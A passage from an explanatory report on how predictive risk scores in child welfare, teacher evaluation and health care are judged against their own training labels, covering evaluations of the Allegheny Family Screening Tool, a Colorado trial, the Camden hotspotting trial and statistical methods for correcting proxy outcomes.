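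The tool had no influence on the mandatory investigations, so the researchers could use them as a comparison group for removals within three months of a report. The gap between Black and white removal rates narrowed by about 1.8 points among reports that screeners could close and by about 0.1 points among mandatory investigations. The difference between these changes gives an estimated effect of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap.

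The subtraction removes the effect of any change that influenced both kinds of report equally, but not the effect of the new home-visit rule, which applied only to reports that screeners could close. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.9 points implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a very slight increase.

### Judging a tool by its own label

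A narrower gap could be good or bad for children, depending on which families the county stopped investigating. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of mistake: closed reports where any child entered foster care within six months (false negatives), and investigations where no child did (false positives).

False negatives fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of Black reports and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of white reports. False positives fell from 42.8 to 41.2 percent for Black reports and from 37.0 to 35.6 percent for white reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool narrowed the gap between the two groups while making children in both better off.

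Both measures depend on whether a child is removed from the home, which is also the outcome the tool was trained to predict. A tool that sends investigators to families likely to lose a child will tend to reduce these errors whether or not it finds more children in danger.

Suppose a county has two groups of 100 reports, each about one child, and can investigate only one group. Each group includes 10 children in serious danger. Officials watch the first group more closely, so 8 of its children will enter foster care within six months, compared with 4 in the second, whichever group the county investigates. Screeners used to investigate the second group, but they switch to the first because of scores from a tool trained to predict removals into foster care. False negatives, the children who enter foster care but were not investigated, fall from 8 to 4. False positives, the children who were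 investigated but do not enter foster care, fall from 96 to 92. The county still fails to investigate 10 children in serious danger, the same number as before.

In a footnote, Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the county removes only maltreated children. They argue that the tool probably did not change how often removals are mistaken, so a change in the error rates is still informative about children's welfare. But in the example, officials treat each group as they did before, and the measured errors still fall because the tool changes which group they visit. Evidence of racial bias in removals elsewhere gives reason to worry that this could happen in practice.

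Under a second definition, the researchers counted an investigation as a false positive if it confirmed no allegation. By that definition, false positives fell by 18 percent for both groups. Confirmed allegations are not the tool's label, but its developers had rejected them as a label because such findings meant little for this kind of report. Among the reports with the highest scores, false positives rose when judged by removals but fell when judged by confirmed allegations.

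Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who helped build the tool, disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company.

### The county's commissioned evaluations

The county considered a randomised trial but decided against one, mainly for practical reasons. Instead, it chose a Stanford team through a competition to carry out an independent evaluation. The team's report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. It also used monthly figures to check whether each outcome departed from its earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series analysis.

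They counted an investigation as accurate if the county took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The accuracy of investigations rose, but the gain partly faded, and did so faster for Black children than for white children. The accuracy of closed reports may have fallen slightly, mostly among children aged 4 to 6, whose households no longer received an automatic home visit.

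These outcomes also overlap with the tool's labels, because its first version predicted re-referrals as well as removals. Investigators do not see the score, but their decision to open a case is still the agency's own judgement of a family.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also pointed out that if people report Black families more readily, a correct decision to close a report about a Black child can look like a mistake because the child is re-referred. About two-thirds of the children whose closed reports counted as mistakes were Black.

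Workers could depart from the tool's recommendations, which also limited what it could change. Between December 2016 and November 2018, the county investigated only 61 percent of the reports in the "mandatory" range, and it investigated 31 percent of those the tool rated low risk.

The second evaluation covered the later model, which predicted only removal. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with children reported before the county had any tool. The rate of removal within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points. It also fell by 1.5 points after mandatory investigations, which leaves 1.2 points that the tool might explain. The rate of new reports within 180 days fell by 1.2 points after an investigation and by 1.4 points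 after a closed report.

The COVID-19 pandemic began five months into the later period, and the county had changed other policies since 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from either.

They treat fewer removals after an investigation as a sign that children are safer. Rittenhouse and colleagues count an investigation without a removal as a false positive, so by their measure the same fall would be a loss of accuracy. A removal can mean that a child came to harm, or that the county found a child in danger and acted. Without a separate measure of harm, researchers cannot tell whether a change in the removal rate is an improvement.

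### How workers responded to miscalculated scores

The software fault that displayed wrong scores until December 2017 created an accidental experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their 27,575 records, each covering one child in one report, came from before and after the tool's launch. In many of the faulty cases, the software had entered a zero where the county's database held a different value.

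Workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the children whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The county opened cases for more than half of the underestimated children it investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of the children whose reports the software marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those whose reports it marked by mistake.

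So workers did not follow the score blindly, but the study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score could still misjudge the danger to a child. Workers could catch the faulty inputs because they could read the right values in the database. They have no equivalent check on the label, because if officials had removed children from one community too readily, the records that workers consulted would contain those removals.

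### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool with random assignment in one of Colorado's largest counties and judged it by hospital records. The tool, built by a team led by Vaithianathan, predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. The county's social workers meet each weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate.

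From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed the teams the scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could compare results with and without the tool. The teams didn't have to follow the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see them.

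Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17 in the group without scores). If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, self-harm and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. All six were less common with the tool, and the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). About 0.6 percent of children in the group with scores had index values in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 1.5 percent in the group without scores.

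This evidence is encouraging but fairly fragile. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the formula that combines them or the comparison of extreme values. A simple count of the relevant visits fell by 13 percent, with a p value of 0.10. Total hospital visits did not change significantly, so a lower willingness to seek care in one group is unlikely to explain the result.

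The choice of outcome made a large difference to the result. The agency's records alone showed no clear benefit. New reports fell by 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect even a 15 percent change in removals.

#### Better choices without following the score

The tool did not lead the teams to investigate more families or to choose more of the high-scoring ones, but their choices seem to have improved. Children whose reports they closed went on to suffer less harm than those whose reports teams closed without the tool. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

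The teams' notes offer a partial explanation. Teams more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family when a score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, leaving the team more time to consider what the caller had just said. Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers cannot rule out that a simple reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well.

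The model predicted a child's risk, but the workers may have been judging how much an investigation would help. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have added little.

So a score trained on removal can help children when workers can override it. This does not establish that removal is a good target, because the workers did not rank families by their scores. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone and investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, children would probably have fared no better than they did with the workers and the tool together. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than its workers did.

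The trial provides little evidence about Black children, since only 170 took part. Their investigation rate fell by about 13 points, but the estimate is imprecise. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income narrowed by at least half, though the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding a problem in the statistical software command they had used.

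#### Children near the cut-off

Allegheny County's default rule allows another test, with an outcome other than removal. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. Families on either side should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes at the threshold can be credited to the rule.

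Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report. The investigations also increased the chance that a parent went to jail. The study supports investigating children near the threshold, but it cannot show whether children with low scores and dangerous homes would have gained more from a visit.

Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* uses data from over a million investigations in 121 counties. After agencies adopted predictive tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among high-risk children. A fall in confirmed cases could mean that fewer children suffered maltreatment, that agencies made fewer unwarranted findings, or that they missed more children in danger.

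### Teacher ratings in Washington and across the country

Value-added scores are calculated from pupils' test results, and the success of a school district's use of them is usually measured by test results too. The Washington studies are informative despite this overlap.

In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just below and just above a cut-off in the city's IMPACT system. Those just below it were rated "minimally effective", which put them at risk of dismissal. The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Among the teachers who stayed, it raised performance by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores.

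Performance here means the next IMPACT score. Teachers could have raised it by teaching better or by learning what observers wanted to see. The design estimates the effect only for teachers near the cut-off.

*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, a follow-up by Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), examines how pupils' results changed when teachers left and were replaced. After low-rated teachers left, results rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. When other teachers left, results tended to fall, but not significantly. The 0.21 gain in mathematics is close to the 0.17 gained by pupils of replaced teachers in the simulation by Chalfin and colleagues, although the two policies selected teachers differently.

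These gains are evidence that Washington could find replacements who were better at raising test scores, though not necessarily better in other ways.

#### Why the gains did not appear nationally

From 2009, the federal government encouraged states to introduce stricter teacher evaluation, and most did, in different years. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) compared changes in states that had begun with changes in states that had not. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on test results, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. Nor did the reforms raise high school graduation or college enrolment by as much as 1 percentage point.

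This is consistent with the Washington studies. Suppose replacing a low-rated teacher raises pupils' results by 0.2 standard deviations, and a state replaces 1 percent of its teachers each year. The average gain across all its pupils would be 0.002 standard deviations, much too small to detect. To reach 0.015 in one year, the state would have to replace 7.5 percent of its teachers, and even Washington dismissed less than 3 percent in 2012.

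The calculation leaves out gains that build up over several years and any improvement among teachers who stay. But a threat of dismissal improves teaching only if teachers believe it. Washington also paid large bonuses to its highest-rated teachers, whereas Bleiberg and colleagues note that the state reforms generally did not raise pay to make up for less secure jobs. They also cite political opposition and districts' limited capacity to run the new systems.

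#### When the test itself becomes less reliable

If teachers respond to high stakes by preparing pupils for the test, the results also become a worse measure of whether the policy worked. Suppose drilling pupils on the format of the questions raises results by 0.05 standard deviations without teaching them any more mathematics. Any evaluation that uses the same test will make the policy look successful. The same happens if staff change pupils' answers. The authorities in Washington were investigating whether staff had done this when the city dismissed Sarah Wysocki.

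Social scientists call this tendency Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell. The more an organisation relies on a number to make decisions, the more reason people have to distort the number and the work it is supposed to measure. The gap between Y and Y* can therefore grow after an organisation starts using a predictive model's score, even if it was small in the training data.

One protection is to test a sample of pupils on an exam that has no consequences for their teachers. Another is to follow pupils to an outcome that teachers have little chance to manipulate, such as college enrolment. Bleiberg and colleagues found no effect on college enrolment, which is informative even if test results are not.

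### Patients with the highest use of hospitals

In health care, the most relevant trial tested extra support for patients, not a risk score. The Camden Coalition, an organisation in New Jersey, became well known for identifying patients who went to hospital repeatedly and giving them intensive support. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home after discharge, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage medicines and apply for benefits.

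Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to this programme or to usual care. All had complex medical and social problems and had been admitted at least once before in the previous six months. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 percent of patients in the programme and 61.7 percent of those receiving usual care were readmitted. After adjustment, the difference was 0.82 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61).

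#### Regression to the mean

Admissions among the programme's patients were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined than in the six months before, but they fell by about as much in the control group, which received usual care. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked like a great success.

This is regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme one next time, because the first result usually reflects some temporary bad luck as well as lasting differences between people.

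In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are very ill and each have an 80 percent chance of a hospital stay in any six months. The other 900 are healthier and each have a 10 percent chance. In the first six months, 80 of the very ill people and 90 of the others go to hospital, and a programme enrols all 170. Even if the programme has no effect, 64 of its very ill patients and 9 of the others will go to hospital in the next six months, so the share of enrolled patients with a hospital stay will fall from 100 percent to 43 percent.

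Teachers' scores also tend to move back towards the average. In the earlier worked example, a class finished 0.20 below its prediction, and the best estimate of the teacher's effect was −0.09. If the district sent this teacher on a useless training course, it could expect the next class to do 0.11 better anyway. A control group solves the problem because its members' scores move back towards the average too.

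#### Whether the neediest benefit most

The 2019 audit found racial bias in using spending as a proxy for need. The Camden trial casts doubt on the further assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. Its patients had very high needs, and the programme did not detectably reduce their hospital readmissions.

Some patients may have been too ill for better coordination to keep them out of hospital, and others may have needed housing or treatment that the programme could not supply. People with fewer problems might have benefited more from the same help, but the trial did not enrol them. The confidence interval also includes a modest benefit of up to about 6 percentage points, and patients may have benefited in ways that readmissions do not measure.

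The trial is also limited as evidence about the health score, because the Coalition chose patients by their recent hospital stays and circumstances instead of predicted spending, and other care programmes may work better. Still, a model trained on a perfect measure of illness would not by itself have made this programme effective. How much a biased score harms the patients it passes over also depends on how much the programme would have helped them. If the audited hospital's programme worked no better than Camden's, those patients were denied fair access to a service, but their health may have suffered little.

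### Which outcomes were independent of the label

The table compares the outcomes that researchers used with the information behind each score or rating.

| Study | Basis of the score or rating | Outcome used to judge it | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, before and after the AFST | Removal, and at first re-referral | Removal; confirmed allegations | No for removal; partly for allegations |
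| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, first evaluation | Removal and re-referral | Further action by the agency; re-referral | Partly |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, second evaluation | Removal | New reports; agency decisions; removal | Partly |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Removal and re-referral | Match with the correct score; opened cases | Partly |
| Grimon and Mills | Removal | Hospital visits | Yes |
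| Rittenhouse and colleagues, default threshold | Removal | Injuries and preventive care | Yes |
| Dee and Wyckoff | IMPACT score | Later IMPACT score | No |
| Adnot and colleagues | IMPACT score, including value-added for some teachers | Test results | Partly |
| Bleiberg and colleagues | Teacher ratings, often including test growth | Test results; graduation and college enrolment | Partly for tests; yes for college enrolment |

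The Camden trial does not fit the table because it used no predictive model. Its researchers chose patients partly by hospital admissions and judged the programme by later admissions, but random assignment kept that overlap from biasing the comparison. Random assignment would not have corrected the false-negative rates in Allegheny County. A trial there could show that the tool reduced removals after closed reports without showing whether it reduced harm.

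Outside measures also have gaps. Hospital records miss most neglect, and college enrolment does not reflect a teacher's influence on pupils who were never likely to enrol. But a tool cannot improve these outcomes merely by getting better at predicting its own label. Allegheny County could test the AFST this way without a new trial. The tool's developers have already matched the county's reports to hospital records to check the scores, and researchers could use the same records to compare children's injuries before and after August 2016.

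## Experiments and reforms that change the prediction target

When Allegheny County dropped re-referral as a label for the AFST, it also changed the tool's inputs, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the label. Obermeyer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with the hospital's data by training three models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and varying only the outcome each model predicted.

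One model predicted a patient's total costs for the year. Another predicted what the researchers call avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

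| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label. Patients at the top of the total-cost model's ranking cost 5.5 times as much as the average patient and have 3.5 times as many active conditions. Patients at the top of the chronic-conditions model's ranking cost 4 times as much as the average patient and have 4.9 times as many active conditions. A hospital that switches from the cost label to the chronic-conditions label therefore selects patients who have more conditions but cost less.

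How much the lost spending matters depends on the hospital's goal for the programme. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management does not reduce costs overall, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. It works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. The top group accounts for 18.7 percent of the costs of those crises under the total-cost model and 18.2 percent under the chronic-conditions model. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies could therefore switch from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions with almost no loss, and the share of Black patients in the top group would nearly double.

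The avoidable-cost model finds the most emergency spending, but its label includes all emergency visits and hospital stays, even those a nurse could not have prevented. The Camden trial showed how hard such admissions can be to prevent.

The 26.7 percent is well below the audit's simulated 46.5 percent, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to forecast. The starting points also differ. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the top group under the commercial score, which the manufacturer had trained on national data, and 14.1 percent under the team's own cost model. The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 percent is the better estimate of the effect of a new label, because nothing else changed.

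The team also compared its models with the hospital's actual enrolment, which covered 1.3 percent of patient-years, 3.3 percent of active chronic conditions and 2.9 percent of costs. If the hospital had given the same number of places to the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions, enrolment would have covered 7.6 percent of conditions and 6.7 percent of costs, and 29.2 percent of the enrolled patients would have been Black. So even a manager who cared only about spending would have done better with the chronic-conditions model than with the hospital's existing process. Doctors may have had good reasons for some of their choices that the data do not include, such as a patient's willingness to take part.

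### The follow-up with the manufacturer

After the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its national data, it began testing solutions with the researchers. They kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The index reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at equal scores by 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

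Some of that improvement was predictable, because the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions. Comparing patients' blood pressure or blood sugar, as the hospital audit did, would have been a more independent test. Evaluations that judge the AFST by removals have a similar overlap between label and test.

The 84 percent figure also comes from a test on stored data, not a change in anyone's care. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in October 2019 that they were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop a better predictor of health, which they hoped to include in a future version of the software. Optum defended the cost model to reporters that autumn. It is unclear whether a revised label ever reached the hospitals that used the software.

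Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are "fixable", and that developers need better labels more than new statistical techniques. This advice suits hospitals, whose records already contain diagnoses and test results, but a child-welfare agency has no comparable record of harm to children it never visited. Statisticians have proposed several remedies for cases like this, where no single recorded outcome is good enough.

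### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Hotline workers sometimes investigate a report because they think a family needs help, even though they don't expect a judge to remove the child. A model trained to predict removal treats such a case as a false alarm. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses the workers' own past decisions to correct for this, but only for the kinds of case on which workers nearly always agree.

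Those cases are hard to find because usually only one worker assesses each report. The researchers first train a model to predict from a family's records whether a worker would investigate. If the predicted probability is above 95 percent or below 5 percent, workers have almost always made the same decision about similar reports. But one person, such as a night-shift worker, may have handled all of those reports. The researchers therefore calculate how much the prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and exclude cases where the result depends on one worker or a few. The workers' decision becomes the label in the remaining cases, and removal stays the label in all others.

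Suppose workers investigated 97 of 100 reports with similar records, and 10 of the 97 ended in removal. A model trained on removal gives such reports a risk of about 10 percent. The merged label counts all 97 as cases that needed attention, so a model trained on it ranks similar reports near the top.

The method also helps with selective labels. If workers close every report of a certain kind, the usual statistical corrections have no outcomes to use for those reports. The merged label records them as low risk because the workers agreed about them.

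De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 reports that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it had the AFST. They held back two outcomes from all the models: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the county offered the family services. They then compared the quarter of investigated reports that each model ranked highest. The model trained on workers' decisions had more substantiated cases and more families offered services in its top quarter than the model trained on removal, but far fewer removals. The model trained on the merged label did considerably better than the removal model on substantiation and services, and about as well on removals.

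This is evidence that removal leaves out things the agency itself treats as important. It is weaker evidence that predicting the merged label would find more children in danger. Investigators decide whether an allegation is substantiated and what services to offer, and they may share the screeners' mistaken beliefs. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not recommend that the county adopt their model without a broader assessment.

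#### When the experts are all wrong

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and the data cannot confirm this. To test what happens when agreeing experts are wrong, the researchers used emergency department records and invented a rule for who needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but the rule also gave priority to patients over 65 and patients in severe pain. Twenty simulated experts assessed the patients.

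The merged label raised the model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.86 when the experts judged the older patients and those in pain accurately, even if they judged other patients poorly. In another simulation, every expert turned away 80 percent of the women who needed priority. The AUC was still 0.81, because the experts were not consistent enough for most of their bias to enter the label. But when every expert turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.60, far lower than with hospital admission alone as the label.

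So the method filters out one worker's prejudice, and even a common tendency, but not a rule that everyone follows. The researchers suggest checking how much the merged label changes the share of each group that the model selects. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations of bias. A large shift is a warning sign but not proof of failure, because a better label can also change these shares, as it did for Black patients in the hospital data. In Allegheny County the shift was small. Among the top quarter of investigated reports, 50.9 percent involved a Black child with the merged label, compared with 52.4 percent with removal as the label.

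### Modelling how a case gets into the records

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) starts from what researchers know about how recorded outcomes differ from the true ones. Its main example is diabetes. An American health survey asks people whether they have ever been diagnosed with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar, so the team could train a model on diagnoses and test how well it predicted the disease itself.

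Earlier research had estimated that 29 percent of people with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. If a group of 1,000 insured people and a group of 1,000 uninsured people each include 140 with diabetes, about 118 of the insured and 99 of the uninsured will have a recorded diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses will predict a lower risk of diabetes for the uninsured, and a clinic that uses it will test fewer of them.

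Mikhaeil and colleagues' model is hierarchical, meaning that it has several layers. A person's characteristics influence an unobserved severity of illness. Anyone whose severity passes a certain threshold has diabetes, but doctors diagnose it only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for uninsured people. The thresholds cannot be determined from diagnosis records, because a group with few diagnoses might be healthy or might be underdiagnosed. The researchers therefore set them to match published rates of undiagnosed diabetes. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it combines such outside knowledge with the data and can reflect any uncertainty about that knowledge in its predictions.

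Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as an input made the estimates worse for the uninsured. The measurement model reduced the average squared error in predicted risk from 0.014 to 0.010, about the same as a model trained on the true disease status (0.011). The share of people classified correctly rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 percent, so the benefit is mainly more accurate risk estimates, which matter to a clinic deciding whom to test.

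The correction depends on outside figures for the share of diabetes cases that go undiagnosed. If 29 percent of cases among the uninsured are undiagnosed, 99 recorded cases correspond to about 140 real ones. If the true figure is 40 percent, they correspond to 165, and a model corrected with the 29 percent figure still underestimates the risk for the uninsured. The model also assumes that everyone who reports a diabetes diagnosis has the disease.

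Mikhaeil and colleagues examined the effect of wrong assumptions using Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulation of policing and arrests. With the right assumptions, their model predicted offending better than two ordinary models, one that included neighbourhood as an input and one that did not. When they deliberately misstated how neighbourhood policing relates to offending, the predictions became less accurate, and the errors again depended on where a person lived.

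Blood tests can show who has diabetes, but there is no equivalent test for crime. In such cases, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions and reporting how much the predictions change. A similar correction to the AFST would require knowing how often serious harm goes unrecorded for Black children and for white children, and researchers disagree about those rates. The correction may also require a model to use race or another protected characteristic as an input, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn could conflict with laws that require equal treatment.

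### Correcting for past decisions at the same time

The errors in a record can depend on what an institution did. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found a sign of this in the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They treated high costs as a yes-or-no indicator of high medical need. Among patients outside the care programme, the indicator was wrong for 37 percent of those without high need and 39 percent of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, these error rates were 64 and 13 percent.

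Guerdan and colleagues think closer supervision raised the enrolled patients' costs, regardless of their need. But the hospital had chosen candidates for the programme by their predicted costs, so many of them would probably have had high costs anyway. The comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Their method estimates what would happen to each person under a given decision, such as enrolment. For people who received that decision, they assume the class-dependent error described earlier:

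recorded rate = false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × true rate

Anyone who knows the two error rates can calculate the true rate from the recorded one. The method builds this correction into the model's training. It also gives more weight to people who were unlikely to receive the decision but did, so that those who received it resemble the whole population.

The error rates are usually unknown, so the researchers estimate them from "anchors", or facts about the true outcome. If some people are known to have no risk, any cases recorded among similar people must be false positives. If others are certain to have the outcome, any cases missing from their records are false negatives. A reliable estimate of the average risk, perhaps from a survey, can replace either fact.

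In simulated data, the method predicted the true outcome correctly in about 73 to 75 percent of cases when the researchers supplied the error rates, and in 65 to 69 percent when it had to estimate them. A model trained on the true outcome under the relevant decision was right in 77 percent of cases. A model that had the true outcomes but ignored the effect of past decisions was right in only about 61 percent, so perfect labels alone would not have been enough.

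#### When an anchor is false

The correction can make estimates less accurate if an anchor is false. Suppose a county's files show maltreatment for 10 percent of the safest children and 80 percent of those in most danger. An analyst assumes that the true rates are 0 and 100 percent, and so calculates a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. A child with a recorded risk of 45 percent then has an estimated true risk of 50 percent. But if the files miss no maltreated children, and those in most danger have a true risk of only 78 percent, the child's true risk is 39 percent.

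The researchers encountered this problem with data from Oregon, where the state had used a lottery to offer people public health insurance. They took records of new chronic conditions for 12,994 people, added errors of a known size, and tested how well each model recovered the average effect of the offer. The method did poorly when they assumed some people were certain to develop a condition, because the highest risk in the data was about 85 percent. It did well when they used the known average risk and assumed some people had almost no risk. They could choose between these assumptions only because they had the true outcomes, which a developer would not have.

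Two further assumptions limit its use in the cases described earlier. The data must include every confounding factor, but hotline workers also act on what callers tell them. The error rates must also be the same for everyone who received the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption can be unreasonable, as with the hospital's cost label, whose errors differ by race. Their method alone would not correct the racial bias in the health score, but they suggest combining it with others that allow for differences between groups.

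### What health regulators have asked for

Hospitals can often avoid these difficulties by choosing a better label, but they have to notice the problem first. New York's regulators reacted within a day of the audit's publication. Their letter to UnitedHealth, as quoted by Government Technology, covered Impact Pro and "any other data analytics program" that the company could not show to be free of racial bias. The regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare. They also wrote that state law forbids insurers to rely on or promote a discriminatory algorithm, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

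The letter was less precise about the cause. In it, the regulators objected to "relying on historic spending" to assess patients, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). The score used past spending as one of its inputs to predict future spending, its target. Removing past spending from the inputs might have improved the score, but it would still have predicted costs. The regulators demanded results free of discrimination, so their order could also have covered the choice of target. It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

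The Algorithmic Bias Playbook, which Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others published at the University of Chicago in 2021, is a guide for health organisations to check what their algorithms predict. An organisation following it lists its algorithms and records what each one should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. It then checks whether the gap differs between groups, and retrains or stops using the algorithms that fail. The guide is voluntary, so it depends on organisations being willing to check their algorithms.

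Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the federal government issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both software and paper checklists. The rule gave health organisations until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

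That duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, not its target. It would have covered the audited health score because the score used age and sex, though not race. A similar score without those two inputs could fall outside the duty and still underestimate Black patients' needs. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the bias, which in the hospital's case took researchers with access to the patients' medical records.

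## How model builders choose a target and check it

New York's regulators learned of the health score's label from outside researchers, after hospitals had been using the score for years. Developers could catch such problems earlier, while still deciding what to predict. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) ran an experiment on that decision with 48 science and engineering students. All had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem.

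The students worked with a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had to build one model to identify those whose academic performance had suffered and another to identify those whose mental health had. The data recorded neither directly, so for each model they chose a proxy from ten yes-or-no outcomes. They could use one outcome or combine two, counting a student if either applied, which gave 55 options. Whenever they tried one, the software quickly trained a model and displayed its sensitivity, the share of students with the proxy outcome that the model identified. The researchers had picked outcomes that forced a trade-off between relevance to the goal and model performance.

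Each participant used two of the software's four versions. One version made no recommendations. Another ranked the options by sensitivity, and a third ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated by comparing the wording of each option with that of the goal. The fourth put first the options that no other option beat on both sensitivity and relevance.

People who had no recommendations, or only a ranking by sensitivity, chose proxies that were 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations less relevant than those chosen by people who could see relevance scores. Without recommendations, participants typically started with relevant options and drifted towards those with higher sensitivity, apparently without noticing. Whichever version they used, participants on average called their final choice "moderately relevant" and said they had given relevance and sensitivity similar weight.

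Guo and colleagues call this drift performance bias. They suggest that people find it easier to improve a number on a screen than to keep judging relevance for themselves. They measured relevance with the same language model that produced the on-screen scores, which favours participants who could see those scores, but they found the same pattern when they used participants' own judgements. Experts might be less influenced by the numbers than the students were. Because every version trained models quickly, the experiment cannot show whether slower feedback would have prevented the drift.

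Choosing a less relevant target can be reasonable if the model predicts it more reliably. Doctors would like a warning of sepsis 12 hours ahead, but a reliable warning 3 hours ahead may be more useful than an unreliable earlier one.

### Why convenient labels win

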